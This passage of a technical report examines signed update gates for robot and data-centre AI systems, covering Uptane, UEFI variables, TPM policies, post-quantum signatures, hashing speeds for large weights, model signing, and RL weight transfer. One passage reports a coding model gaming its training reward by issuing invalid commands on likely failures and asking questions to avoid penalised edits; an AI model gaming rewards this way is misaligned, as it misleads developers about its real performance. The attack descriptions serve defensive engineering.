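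Smaller controllers may perform "partial verification", in which they check only the Director's Targets file and rely on the car's main controller to compare the two repositories. An attacker who has the Director's key and controls the main controller can make them accept software that nobody placed in the Image repository.

The 2019 survey *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* reported criticism that Uptane was open to rollback because cars did not check updates properly during installation. Version 2.1.0 of the Uptane standard includes a comparison of release counters just before installation, but it only recommends using the counters. A manufacturer that leaves them out still has the version numbers on the signed metadata, but loses the protection designed for a compromised Director. Uptane also does not cover malware that enters a software package before signing, which resembles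 the poisoned knowledge pack.

### Gates for settings

Firmware makers already apply signature checks to individual settings. Most PCs and servers start with firmware that follows the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) standard. This firmware stores settings as named variables. A manufacturer can mark a variable as authenticated, and the firmware then accepts a new value only if it has a valid signature. According to the documentation for Trusted Services, an open-source firmware project, this restricts only writing, so software may still be able to read the variable.

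According to the documentation of iPXE, open-source software for starting computers over a network, an authenticated write begins with a timestamp and a signature, followed by the new value. The signature covers the timestamp, the value and the variable's name, so an attacker cannot reuse it to change a different variable. The firmware also requires the timestamp to be later than the one stored with the previous write, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old update. This check does not need a reliable clock because it only compares two signed timestamps.

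Authentication code can add some protection by refusing updates by default. In U-Boot, a widely used open-source boot loader, the function that authenticates a variable sets its result to "security violation" before it begins checking. If an error makes the function exit early, the write is refused unless the code has already changed that result.

The best-known authenticated variables control Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of start-up software. The variable db lists trusted keys and digests, and dbx lists revoked ones. Changes to either must be signed with a key exchange key, and changes to the list of key exchange keys must be signed with the platform key, which usually belongs to the computer's manufacturer. These variables are safety configuration in the same sense as the robot's, because they are small stored values that limit what the machine may run.

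A TPM can also guard settings in its own small memory, which could hold the robot's speed limit and the digest of its policy file. *SvTPM* (2019), a design for virtual TPMs in data centres, notes that the owner can control read and write access to this memory separately.

TPM 2.0, the current generation, can attach a policy to a memory location. The location stores a digest that represents the conditions for a write. When software wants to write, it opens a session with an empty policy digest, and the TPM updates this digest each time the software meets a condition. *Citizen Electronic Identities using TPM 2.0* (2014) gives the calculation for a condition that compares a number with a value stored in the TPM:

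new digest = H(old digest ∥ command code ∥ arguments ∥ name of the stored value)

H is a hash function, and ∥ joins values end to end. The TPM allows the write only if the final digest equals the one stored with the location. Software that skips a condition ends up with a different digest.

One possible condition is a signature from a particular key, which the TPM checks with the command TPM2_PolicySigned. The signature can cover a digest of the exact write command, including the new speed limit of 1,200. Without this digest, the signature authorises the session but not a particular value, so an intruder who controls the operating system can use it to write 3,000. The signature can also cover a nonce from the TPM, which prevents replay, but the manufacturer then has to sign while the session is open and cannot keep the private key offline. To keep the key offline, a policy could instead accept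 a signature prepared in advance, but only while a stored counter has a certain value.

### Choosing an algorithm for a robot that lasts 15 years

A device's verification keys can stay in use longer than the people who installed them planned. Secure Boot relied for years on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot update released to all, hours ahead of expiry* (2026) gives expiry dates of 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026 for three of them, and reports that Microsoft had been distributing replacements since 2024. Some computers first needed new firmware from their manufacturer, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026).

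Computers that missed the change still start because they continue to accept old signatures. The expiry date only stops Microsoft from signing new software with the old keys, as Fedora Magazine's *What you need to know about the Microsoft Secure Boot certificate expiration* (2026) explains. But these computers stop receiving new boot-level protections, including revocations of malicious boot software.

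A robot built in 2026 could still be working in 2041. If its root public key and verification code are in unchangeable memory, the manufacturer cannot replace them. Most devices now use elliptic-curve signatures such as Ed25519, the scheme in the Raspberry Pi experiment. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one and sign any update. Designers of long-lived devices therefore have to consider post-quantum schemes, which should resist such computers.

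| Scheme | Basis | Public key | Signature | NIST security category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curve | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | None |
| XMSS, tree height 16 | Hash function | 68 bytes | 2,692 bytes | 5 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Lattice | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 2 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Lattice | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 5 |

The post-quantum figures come from *Time-Based State-Management of Hash-Based Signature CAs for VPN-Authentication* (2025). NIST's categories run from 1 to 5, with 5 the strongest against quantum attack. An extra 2 or 3 KB is trivial next to 14 GB of weights and tolerable for a 20 KB policy file. But the XMSS signature is more than 1,300 times as long as a two-byte speed limit, so a manufacturer would do better to sign many settings together.

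*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) reports that experts recommend hash-based schemes mostly for uses such as firmware signing and secure boot. The security of these schemes depends on a hash function, which the robot already needs for computing digests. ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and a mathematical advance could weaken it.

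Each XMSS signature uses up a one-time key, and anyone who sees two different messages signed with the same key may be able to forge a signature on a third. The signing computer therefore needs a reliable counter to track which keys it has used. Restoring it from a backup could set the counter back and cause it to reuse keys. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) gives the number of signatures as 2ʰ for a tree of height h, so height 16 allows 65,536. A manufacturer that signs one release a day would take 179 years to use them all, but one that signs separate instructions every day for each of 1,000 robots, as an Uptane Director might, would run out in 65 days.

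SLH-DSA, another hash-based scheme, needs no counter, but its signatures are 7,856 to 17,088 bytes even in category 1. Falcon, a lattice scheme, has 656-byte signatures in the same category, but signing uses floating-point arithmetic, and NIST had not published a standard for it as of January 2026.

Uptane's separation of roles lets a manufacturer use different signature schemes for different keys. XMSS suits the Root key, which is rarely used and may have to stay trustworthy for the robot's whole life. ML-DSA suits the Director's key, which is used constantly, and the manufacturer can use the Root key to authorise a replacement if someone finds a weakness in ML-DSA. The robot must have code to verify signatures from both schemes, and its manufacturer needs a safe way to add a third.

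## Can the gate handle updates the size of model weights?

To check a signature over a model, a processor has to read every byte of the weights and compute a digest. Security chips in control units normally handle firmware of a few megabytes. The robot's weights take up 14 GB, and the data-centre model takes up 2 TB, or 1 TB if its operator stores each parameter in one byte instead of two. An ordinary control unit's HSM is far too slow to hash that much data, so designers use it to authenticate a short digest and leave the hashing to a faster processor.

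### How long hashing takes

Automotive HSMs do only a few jobs. One of the earliest and most widespread is secure boot, in which unchangeable start-up code uses the HSM to verify firmware before the control unit runs it (*Automotive HSMs*, 2026). HSMs also authenticate short messages between control units. Capra (2025), in *Performance analysis of MAC algorithms*, tested an Infineon HSM on messages of 8 and 16 bytes, which are typical sizes on a car's internal network. The robot's weights would fill 875 million of the 16-byte messages.

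For longer data, wolfSSL measured its own software on an HSM from the same Infineon family, with a 100 MHz processor and 96 KB of working memory. The software computed SHA-256 at 2.05 MB/s, and at that speed hashing 14 GB takes almost two hours. The small memory is not an obstacle, because SHA-256 processes data 64 bytes at a time.

wolfSSL does not specify whether the test used the HSM's built-in hashing circuit, and such circuits can be much faster. Texas Instruments (2025) gives 0.866 milliseconds for a circuit in a 32 MHz microcontroller to hash an image of 64 "kb". This works out to about 9 MB/s if "kb" means kilobits and 76 MB/s if it means kilobytes.

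Ordinary processors in small devices are not much faster. Oryx Embedded's *Crypto Benchmark on TC397 MCU* gives 3.10 MB/s for the 300 MHz main processor of an Infineon car chip. STMicroelectronics' *Cryptographic performance on STM32H7 series V4.x* gives 15.1 MB/s for a 400 MHz microcontroller.

The best evidence on larger processors comes from *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which describes a system for checking models on graphics processors (GPUs). It reports that a conventional processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model of 8,623 MB, depending on the hash function. The slowest function therefore runs at 332 MB/s. SHA-256 should be faster, because current Intel and AMD processors have special instructions for it. The GPU was up to 269 times as fast as the conventional processor, a speedup measured with the SHA-3 hash function. If SHA-3 was also the function that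 took 26 seconds, the GPU hashed about 89 GB/s.

The table uses these rates and two round figures, 50 MB/s for a small hashing circuit and 2 GB/s for a server processor running SHA-256.

| Processor | Rate | 4 MB of firmware | 14 GB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive HSM | 2.05 MB/s | 2 seconds | 1.9 hours | 5.6 days |
| Car chip's main processor | 3.10 MB/s | 1.3 seconds | 1.3 hours | 3.7 days |
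| 400 MHz microcontroller | 15.1 MB/s | 0.3 seconds | 15 minutes | 18 hours |
| Hashing circuit (round figure) | 50 MB/s | 0.08 seconds | 4.7 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| Large processor, slowest function | 332 MB/s | 0.01 seconds | 42 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Server processor (round figure) | 2 GB/s | 0.002 seconds | 7 seconds | 8.3 minutes |
| GPU (estimate) | 89 GB/s | Negligible | 0.16 seconds | 11 seconds |

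An owner might accept a two-hour check once per update, but the weights are in ordinary storage, so the robot has to check them every time it loads them.

### Authenticating a root digest

The HSM can verify a signature over a 32-byte digest of the weights and keep that digest in protected storage, such as a block of an RPMB partition. A faster processor then hashes the weights and compares the result with the stored digest.

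The HSM's signature check takes the same time for any size of model. Wu (2026), in *CC27xx HSM Timing Benchmarks*, measured 41.5 milliseconds for one check on the HSM of a small Texas Instruments wireless chip. Software on the same chip needed about 4 seconds. The Infineon HSM that would take two hours to hash the robot's weights can check a signature in 510 milliseconds, according to wolfSSL, even though that signature uses a larger elliptic curve.

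When SHA-256 hashes a file in the usual way, each step needs the result of the step before, so extra processor cores do not help. A hash tree divides the data into blocks that can be hashed separately, which lets a GPU hash thousands of them at once. The digests are then hashed in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until only the root digest remains.

A toy hash function simple enough to calculate by hand takes two numbers, multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. Suppose a model has eight weights in four blocks, and an update changes one weight in block 3 from 8 to 9.

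| Part of the tree | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1, containing 12 and 40 | 36 + 280 = 316, so **16** | 16 |
| Block 2, containing 7 and 25 | 21 + 175 = 196, so **96** | 96 |
| Block 3, containing 31 and 8, then 31 and 9 | 93 + 56 = 149, so **49** | 93 + 63 = 156, so **56** |
| Block 4, containing 19 and 22 | 57 + 154 = 211, so **11** | 11 |
| Blocks 1 and 2 together | 48 + 672 = 720, so **20** | 20 |
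| Blocks 3 and 4 together | 147 + 77 = 224, so **24** | 168 + 77 = 245, so **45** |
| Root | 60 + 168 = 228, so **28** | 60 + 315 = 375, so **75** |

The update changes three of the seven digests: block 3's own and the two above it. The computer can reuse the other four if it has kept them somewhere safe. The manufacturer then signs the new root, 75.

A device can also check one block without having the others. To check the original block 3, it needs only the digest of block 4 (11) and the combined digest of blocks 1 and 2 (20). It hashes block 3 to get 49, combines 49 with 11 to get 24, and combines 20 with 24 to get 28, which matches the signed root. The two extra digests can come from an untrusted source, because with a real hash function nobody can feasibly find false values that lead to the same root.

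The toy function lacks this property. A block containing 24 and 11 also has the digest 49, so an attacker could substitute it for the original block 3. With SHA-256, no known method can find such a substitute in a practical amount of time.

Even with SHA-256, the manifest has to include the data length and block size. Otherwise an attacker could present digests from inside the tree as if they were weights. In the example, a two-block file containing 16 and 96, then 49 and 11, has the same root as the original four blocks.

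Gan and Ghodsi use blocks of 8,192 bytes, which would divide the robot's 14 GB into 1.7 million blocks with 21 levels of pairing above them. After a change to one block, the computer recalculates only 22 of about 3.4 million digests, which helps with delta updates. Checking one block requires 21 other digests, or 672 bytes. Each chip in a data centre can therefore check its own share of the model against the signed root. If 32 chips divide 2 TB equally, each has to hash 62.5 GB, and they can do so in parallel.

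Gan and Ghodsi also tried lattice hashing, which adds up the digests of all the blocks instead of pairing them. When a block changes, the computer subtracts the old digest from the total and adds the new one, without a stored tree. However, a device can't use the total to check a single block. An attacker could invent a block, subtract its digest from the correct total and claim that the remainder is the sum of the other blocks' digests.

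### What the robot has to trust

The HSM knows the correct root digest but never sees the weights, so the check depends on the software that reads them. The robot could load a model as follows:

1. At start-up, the HSM verifies the program that hashes and loads the weights. For a program of 4 MB, this takes about 2 seconds.
2. The program gets the root digest from protected storage, through an authenticated read.
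3. It copies the weights into memory that no other software can change, and computes the root from that copy.
4. If the two roots match, it starts the model from the same copy. If they differ, it refuses to start the model and goes back to the previous version or stops the robot.

An attacker who can alter the hashing program can make it skip the weights and return the expected digest. Comparing the digests inside the HSM does not prevent this, because the HSM cannot verify that the 32 bytes it receives were computed from the weights. The program therefore needs to run in isolation, for example in a TEE.

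As in the BIOS update, checking a protected copy stops an intruder from swapping the file between the check and its use, but it does not detect later changes to the memory holding that copy. The loader also has to reject a file that doesn't match, not just record the mismatch.

If the weights do not fit in memory, the program has to read them in parts. It can safely discard a part after hashing it only if it checks that part again when it next reads it from the disk. The hash tree lets it check one part without rehashing all the weights.

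### Hashing on the GPU

GPUs run most large models, and some can load weights from storage without passing them through the main processor. A check on the main processor would require sending the weights by a longer route. Sentry instead hashes them after they arrive in GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi argue that users should be able to do this every time they load a model, because insiders can tamper with stored copies. They cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

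The experiment compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU with a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor. The six models included two image classifiers and several language models, and ranged from 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The Threadripper ran the usual sequential method from Sigstore, a widely used set of software-signing tools, while the GPU built hash trees.

In its fastest arrangement, the GPU was from 11 times (GPT2 with SHA-256) to 269 times (GPT2-XL with SHA-3) as fast as the main processor. Other arrangements gained less, and with SHA-256, one was only 1.1 times as fast for one model.

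Part of the gain comes from the tree rather than the GPU. A sequential hash uses only one of the main processor's 64 cores, so a tree computed on all of them would probably narrow the gap.

Hashing can also require a lot of extra memory. GPU software often scatters a model's layers across memory, and copying them into one continuous area before hashing doubles the memory the model needs. Sentry's fastest version hashes the layers where they are, which reduced the extra memory for GPT2-XL from 8,623 MB to 54 MB. In Sentry's tests, four types of NVIDIA GPU computed identical digests, so a publisher and a user can have different hardware.

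Signing one digest took 8.94 milliseconds. Sentry can also sign a separate digest for each layer, which lets an auditor confirm that a developer changed only certain layers. Signing the 932 layer digests of one image classifier took 38.4 milliseconds.

Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory to sign on the GPU. This gives up the protection of an HSM or an offline computer for very little benefit, since a publisher could hash the weights on the GPU and send only the digest to the HSM.

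GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, has less than a quarter as many parameters as the robot's model and about 1/600 as many as the data-centre model. It showed the greatest gains, which is encouraging for larger models, but the researchers did not test a model split across several GPUs.

Sentry is also a software library rather than a write gate. Gan and Ghodsi assume the user's computer runs the verification honestly, and suggest that secure areas inside newer GPUs could make this assumption less important. For the robot or the data centre, Sentry could supply the fast hashing, but the designer would still have to add the protected root digest and a loader that rejects weights whose digest doesn't match it.

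### Larger claims without measurements

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose combining fast hashing with that kind of hardware protection. A GPU would hash the weights inside an isolated environment that also contains the running model, and the hardware could then attest to the result. They discuss models of 100 GB to 1 TB and claim that their method takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte.

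Their paper contains no measurements that support this speed. The "Performance Results" section is empty, and a later section on scaling describes trends without times. The paper's estimates for main processors are more plausible. It gives 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s.

The claimed speed cannot include delivering the weights to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara give 32 GB/s for PCIe 5.0, the connection between a GPU and the rest of the computer. At that rate, 1 GB takes 31 milliseconds to transfer and 1 TB takes 31 seconds. If a GPU hashes as fast as Sentry's appears to, moving the weights takes longer than hashing them. The computer has to move them anyway to run the model, so if it hashes each part while the next arrives, the check might add little to the loading time.

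The hardware protection is also still planned. The paper's comparison lists attestation and tamper-proof verification as features that will depend on TDX Connect, an Intel technology for extending a protected environment from the main processor to a GPU.

The paper's sample code shows how easily a loader can omit the essential check. It computes the model file's digest and marks the model as verified without comparing the digest with anything. It checks signatures only if the user supplies keys. It then opens the file a second time to load the model, so an intruder could replace the file after the check. For models too large for GPU memory, the paper's method hashes one part at a time and then frees the memory, which allows the same attack unless the loader checks each part again. These flaws are in the examples rather than the idea, but anyone who copied the code would get a loader that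 hashes quickly and doesn't block unauthorized updates.

### Signed models in public catalogues

Model publishers have adopted a common signature format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) to let users confirm who published a model and that nobody has changed it since. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that an OMS manifest lists every file in a model with its digest, and one signature covers the whole list.

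The signature is in a separate file, so publishers do not have to change or repackage the model. They can sign with their own keys or certificates, or use Sigstore to link the signature to an online identity instead of a long-lived key.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of them takes up 131.43 GB. IBM signs its Granite models in the same way, but describes the feature as experimental and warns that later versions may not be compatible.

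To verify either company's models, the user has to install and run a verification tool. OMS does not force any device to run this check. If an intruder replaces the robot's weights and deletes the signature file, a loader that doesn't check for a signature will run the new weights. NVIDIA's catalogue shows a "Signed" badge beside each signed model, but the badge has no effect on the computer that downloads the model.

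A robot manufacturer could make OMS part of a gate by writing a loader that requires a valid signature and checks it with a public key that an intruder cannot replace. NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from the company's catalogue server. A robot should instead leave the factory with the key, or a digest of it, in protected storage.

The manufacturer would also have to add protection against rollback. Maruseac and colleagues do not include a release number, an expiry date or the device's identity in the contents they list. They describe an optional section for extra information that could hold these fields, but as a future feature.

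### Protecting weights as the accelerator reads them

In many small AI computers, the main processor and the accelerator that runs the model share one memory. In a robot built this way, an intruder who controls the operating system can reach the weights after the loader has checked them. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) showed that a program with administrator rights could copy every weight of three models from the memory of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer often used in robots, without needing to exploit a software flaw.

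Tessera is a design for a small circuit between the shared memory and the accelerator. The weights stay encrypted in the shared memory, and the circuit decrypts them 64 bytes at a time as the accelerator reads them. The decrypted weights exist only in the accelerator's internal memory, which the main processor cannot read.

The circuit uses a form of AES called counter mode. It encrypts the address of each piece, together with a value unique to the model, to produce a string of apparently random bits called a keystream. It then combines the keystream with the encrypted weights by exclusive-or:

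weights = encrypted weights ⊕ keystream

The keystream depends on the address but not on the weights, so the circuit can generate it while waiting for the memory to respond. On three computers, Naskar measured 4.2 to 16.8 nanoseconds for generating the keystream and 38.7 to 71.6 nanoseconds for the memory to respond. From these figures, he calculated that the circuit could deliver 22.1 GB/s, or 98.4% of the memory's maximum speed. Nobody has built the chip, and Naskar describes the calculated speeds as ideal upper limits.

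This encryption provides secrecy but not integrity. Exclusive-or works on each bit separately, so flipping one bit of the encrypted weights flips the same bit of the decrypted weights. In common 16-bit formats, the first bit of a weight is its sign. An attacker who can write to the memory could change a weight from 0.5 to −0.5 without knowing the key, and the circuit would not detect the change. If the attacker moves encrypted weights to a different address, the circuit decrypts them to nonsense and still passes the result to the accelerator.

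Naskar calls this gap critical for security and sketches a solution in which each 64-byte piece would have its own MAC and a hash tree would protect all the MACs. Secure hardware would hold the tree's root, and a mismatch would stop the transfer. He leaves the detailed design and its timing to later work.

The MACs could take up a lot of memory and bandwidth for a model the size of the robot's. With a typical tag of 16 bytes, 14 GB of weights would need 3.5 GB of tags, which the accelerator would also have to read from memory. One tag for every 4,096 bytes would reduce the total to 55 MB, but the circuit would then have to fetch all 4,096 bytes to check any part of them. Some layers need only 128 bytes at a time, so for those layers the circuit would read 32 times as much data as the accelerator uses. Naskar designed Tessera to avoid this kind of overhead.

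## Can the gate keep up with how often AI systems change?

A server processor can hash the robot's 14 GB of weights in about seven seconds, which is an unnoticeable delay if the weights change once a month. But the manufacturer also needs a new signature, counter value and approval for each change, and some of these will run out sooner than others if the weights change every few minutes.

### How often each object changes

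Designers of car electronics expected few changes. Over a 15-year life, a SHE key slot's 100 guaranteed writes allow one every 55 days.

Some deployed AI models change much faster. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, trains its Composer model on customers' responses to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026. At that pace, Composer could change about 1,750 times a year.

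System prompts and safety filters have no regular update schedule. Their operator can edit a text file or a threshold in minutes without retraining anything, so many edits may fall on the day of an incident and none in the following month. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt took place at about 3:15 in the morning. A gate for prompts and filters therefore has to handle the busiest hour, which may come at night, rather than just the average load over a year.

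### New weights after every training step

Weights change most often during reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a training step adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) compares 16 open-source RL libraries that use one group of machines for inference, which generates the attempts, and a separate group for training, which computes the new weights. The training machines must keep sending new weights to the inference machines, or the attempts come from an outdated model.

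Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) describes training steps of under five minutes for GLM-5, a model of roughly this size, which means at least 288 new sets of weights a day. Developers have therefore worked hard to transfer weights faster. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues) and *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (LMSYS) both give transfer times for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives measurements for a much slower route between two distant data centres.

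| Source | Weights | Setup | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Kimi K2, 2 TB | 32 training and 16 inference nodes, each with 8 H100 GPUs | 7.53 seconds |
| LMSYS | Kimi K2 in an 8-bit format, about 1 TB | 32 training and 32 inference nodes, each with 8 H100 GPUs | 53 seconds by broadcast, 7.2 seconds by direct transfer |
| Prime Intellect | GLM-5.2, 1.6 TB (about 800 billion parameters) | 8 training and 4 inference nodes, each with 8 H200 GPUs | 86.1 seconds by broadcast, 3.9 seconds by direct transfer |
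| Jiang and colleagues | A full checkpoint of a trillion parameters | Object storage between two Amazon cloud regions | 87.5 minutes |

Hashing could keep up with these transfers. Each of Prime Intellect's 32 inference GPUs received roughly 110 GB, which would take 1.2 seconds to hash at the estimated GPU rate of 89 GB/s. That adds a lot to 3.9 seconds but very little to a step of several minutes.

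Finding a place for the check is harder. In the direct transfer that LMSYS describes, the sender overwrites the inference machine's live weights in memory. A gate cannot inspect the data first, so it would have to hash the weights afterwards and keep the model paused until they passed. Prime Intellect's inference machines first copy the weights into a separate staging area, where a gate could check them. The check has to happen before the machines convert the weights to an 8-bit format, or the digest will not match the trainer's.

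When a model spans many chips, all the chips must also switch to an update together. If 31 chips accept an update and one rejects it, the machine is left with an untested mixture of two models. Jiang and colleagues' system handles the same problem in ordinary transfers by putting a new version into use only after every receiver has applied it. If the attempt fails partway, the system resends the complete set of changes.

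### A gate at the release boundary

During ordinary RL, the inference machines produce practice attempts that no customer or robot depends on. The developer can therefore let the weights change 288 times a day inside the training system and place the gate where a finished checkpoint leaves that system. If a two-week training run produces one release, the gate handles one approval instead of about 4,000.

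The transfers inside the training system still need protection from tampering, particularly when they cross other companies' networks. The training machines can sign each transfer automatically, without anyone first judging the weights safe to release.

This arrangement relies on practice attempts having no effect outside the training system. Many RL tasks now involve tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and a half-trained model with access to real tools can do serious damage. A gate can help by guarding the list of tools and network addresses the model may use. That list can stay the same for weeks while the weights change every few minutes.

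A deployed system that keeps learning no longer has such a boundary. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from customers' sessions, computes new weights, runs evaluations to check for regressions, and releases the checkpoint if the results are good. A gate could require the evaluation system to sign each checkpoint before release, but the signature would be only as informative as the evaluations.

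Jackson and colleagues give two examples of what an evaluation would have to catch. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the scoring. In both cases the weights came from the proper training system, so they would have passed a check of their origin.

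A robot that adjusted its own weights on the warehouse floor would be even harder to handle, because the manufacturer would never have seen the weights it was supposed to sign. Secure hardware could sign the new weights instead, but the signature would prove only that an approved learning program had produced them. The manufacturer would have to rely on limits outside the model, such as the speed setting in the motor controller.

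### Why so few weights change in one step

Sending a complete model after every training step is impractical on slow connections. *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) reports that copying a model of 8 billion parameters can take more than 100 seconds, while generating the practice attempts usually takes tens of seconds. Several groups therefore send delta updates, which contain only the changes to the model. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) reports that about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights are unchanged by a step.

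A small update can leave a stored weight unchanged because of rounding. The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps about eight significant binary digits, so a weight of 0.01 has to move by roughly 0.01 ÷ 256, or 0.00004, before its stored value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put a typical update at about 0.000003, so it takes around 13 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. The training machines keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small updates add up.

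Miahi and Belilovsky measured five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters over 400 steps. On average, about 1% of the weights changed in each step, and the figure never exceeded 2%. Jiang and colleagues found that between 0.6% and 1.2% changed in six other models, though they averaged only the first five steps. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives an average delta of 20.3 GiB for a 1,024 GiB checkpoint, or 1.98%.

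### Would a hash tree save any work?

If only 1% of the weights change, a hash tree might seem to need only 1% of the hashing. But a block of 8,192 bytes holds 4,096 weights, and it needs a new digest if any of them changes. If each weight has a 1% chance of changing, independently of the others, the chance that the whole block stays the same is:

0.99⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸

All 1.7 million blocks in the robot's model would almost certainly change, so the robot would have to rehash all 14 GB. Smaller blocks would not help much. To have an even chance of staying the same, a block could contain only 69 weights, or 138 bytes, and the digests in the tree would then take up about 6.5 GB.

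The tree would save more if the changes came in clusters. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that they do. It compared five models that different RL runs had produced from the same starting model, and found that the changed weights formed stripes along the rows of some matrices and the columns of others. Files usually store a matrix row by row, so row stripes could leave some blocks untouched, but a column stripe crosses every row and would touch nearly every block.

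These stripes come from whole training runs, in which roughly half the weights had changed, so they do not show how many blocks change in one step. Miahi and Belilovsky study single steps and write that changed weights "tend to cluster". Their evidence is that files became 13% more compressible when they stored the gaps between changed positions instead of the positions themselves. That would probably happen without clusters too, since at a 1% change rate the average gap is only 100, and small numbers compress well. Wei (2026) notes that each step changes weights in every one of a model's tensors, the arrays that hold its weights, so no tensor can be skipped.

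None of these studies counted unchanged blocks. Changes would have to be very tightly clustered to leave many blocks untouched. Half the blocks in some part of the model would stay the same only if the change rate there were as low as 0.017%, about one-sixtieth of the average. Until someone counts the unchanged blocks, designers should assume that each training step requires a full rehash.

### Signing the delta or checking the result

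The manufacturer could avoid the rehash by signing only the delta. For a model the size of the robot's, Miahi and Belilovsky's deltas averaged 108 MB, so the robot would have to hash less than 1% as much data. The signature would prove that the delta was authentic, but not that the robot had applied it correctly to the right starting weights.

Jiang and colleagues encode most changes as masks of the bits to flip. For example, changing the last four bits of a weight from 0001 to 0010 requires the mask 0011, because the last two bits differ. If an earlier fault has left 0101 in the robot's memory, the same mask produces 0110, so the weight is still wrong even though the mask's signature is valid. Applying the mask twice by mistake restores the old value. Sending the new value itself would correct this weight, but an error in any of the 99% of weights that the delta doesn't change would remain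 in every later version.

Miahi and Belilovsky therefore check both the delta and the weights it produces. The trainer signs a manifest containing the files' digests, and each delta comes with a digest of the complete weights that should result. After applying the delta, the inference machine hashes its whole model and compares the result with that digest. If they differ, it discards the weights and starts again from the last full checkpoint, which the trainer publishes every 50 steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model on a 400 Mbit/s connection, the process took 3.9 seconds, including 0.8 seconds of hashing. That implies a hashing rate of 17.5 GB/s, far more than one processor core can manage with SHA-256, so the software presumably hashed many parts at once.

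In the sample code in Hugging Face's post on delta updates, the receiving program downloads the delta, applies it and loads the weights without checking a signature or comparing the result against a digest. That may be acceptable for an experiment whose storage only the researchers can write to, but a gate would need both checks.

Deltas are also less useful for the updates robots would receive, because many training steps separate one release from the next. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of unchanged weights falls as RL training continues. Zhu and colleagues compared published models with the versions they started from and found that 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after RL, but only 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.

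In Hugging Face's format, each changed weight takes six bytes before compression, four for its position and two for its value. A complete copy takes two bytes per weight, so a delta is smaller only if fewer than a third of the weights have changed. For the robot's model, the delta would be 3.4 GB if 8% of the weights changed and 27 GB, almost twice the size of the model, if 64% changed.

### Adapters as separate signed objects

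An adapter makes updates small by design. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer leaves the original weights fixed and trains two narrow matrices beside each large one. If W is an original matrix, and B and A are the two narrow ones, the model behaves as if its weights were:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. If all the robot's weights were in matrices of this size, its adapter would take up 109 MB. At rank 2, it would take up 13.7 MB and fit inside an RPMB partition. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that even rank 1 can match full training in RL, but Hugging Face found in a survey that few RL libraries supported LoRA well.

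The manufacturer could sign the 14 GB base model once a year and a new adapter every week. The adapter's manifest would have to include the base model's digest, because the same adapter could have different effects on a different base model. The robot would check the two files separately before combining them, since the combined weights would match neither digest.

A small adapter can greatly change the model's behaviour, so it needs the same approval as new weights. A loader that verifies the base model but accepts any adapter protects very little. If the robot can load several adapters together, the manifest should list the permitted combinations, because adapters that passed their tests separately may be unsafe together.

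### Counters, fuses and flash wear

Every accepted update uses up a counter value. At one write a second, SHE's 28-bit counter would last 8.5 years and RPMB's 32-bit counter 136 years, but the memory around a counter would wear out much sooner.

Each block of flash memory tolerates a limited number of rewrites, and 10,000 is a reasonable round figure. Some chips record version numbers in fuses, which are bits that the chip can change only once. The table assumes that such a chip has 64 fuses and burns one for each update.

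| Storage | Updates available | One a second | One every 5 minutes | One every 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | 64 | 64 seconds | 5.3 hours | 13 days |
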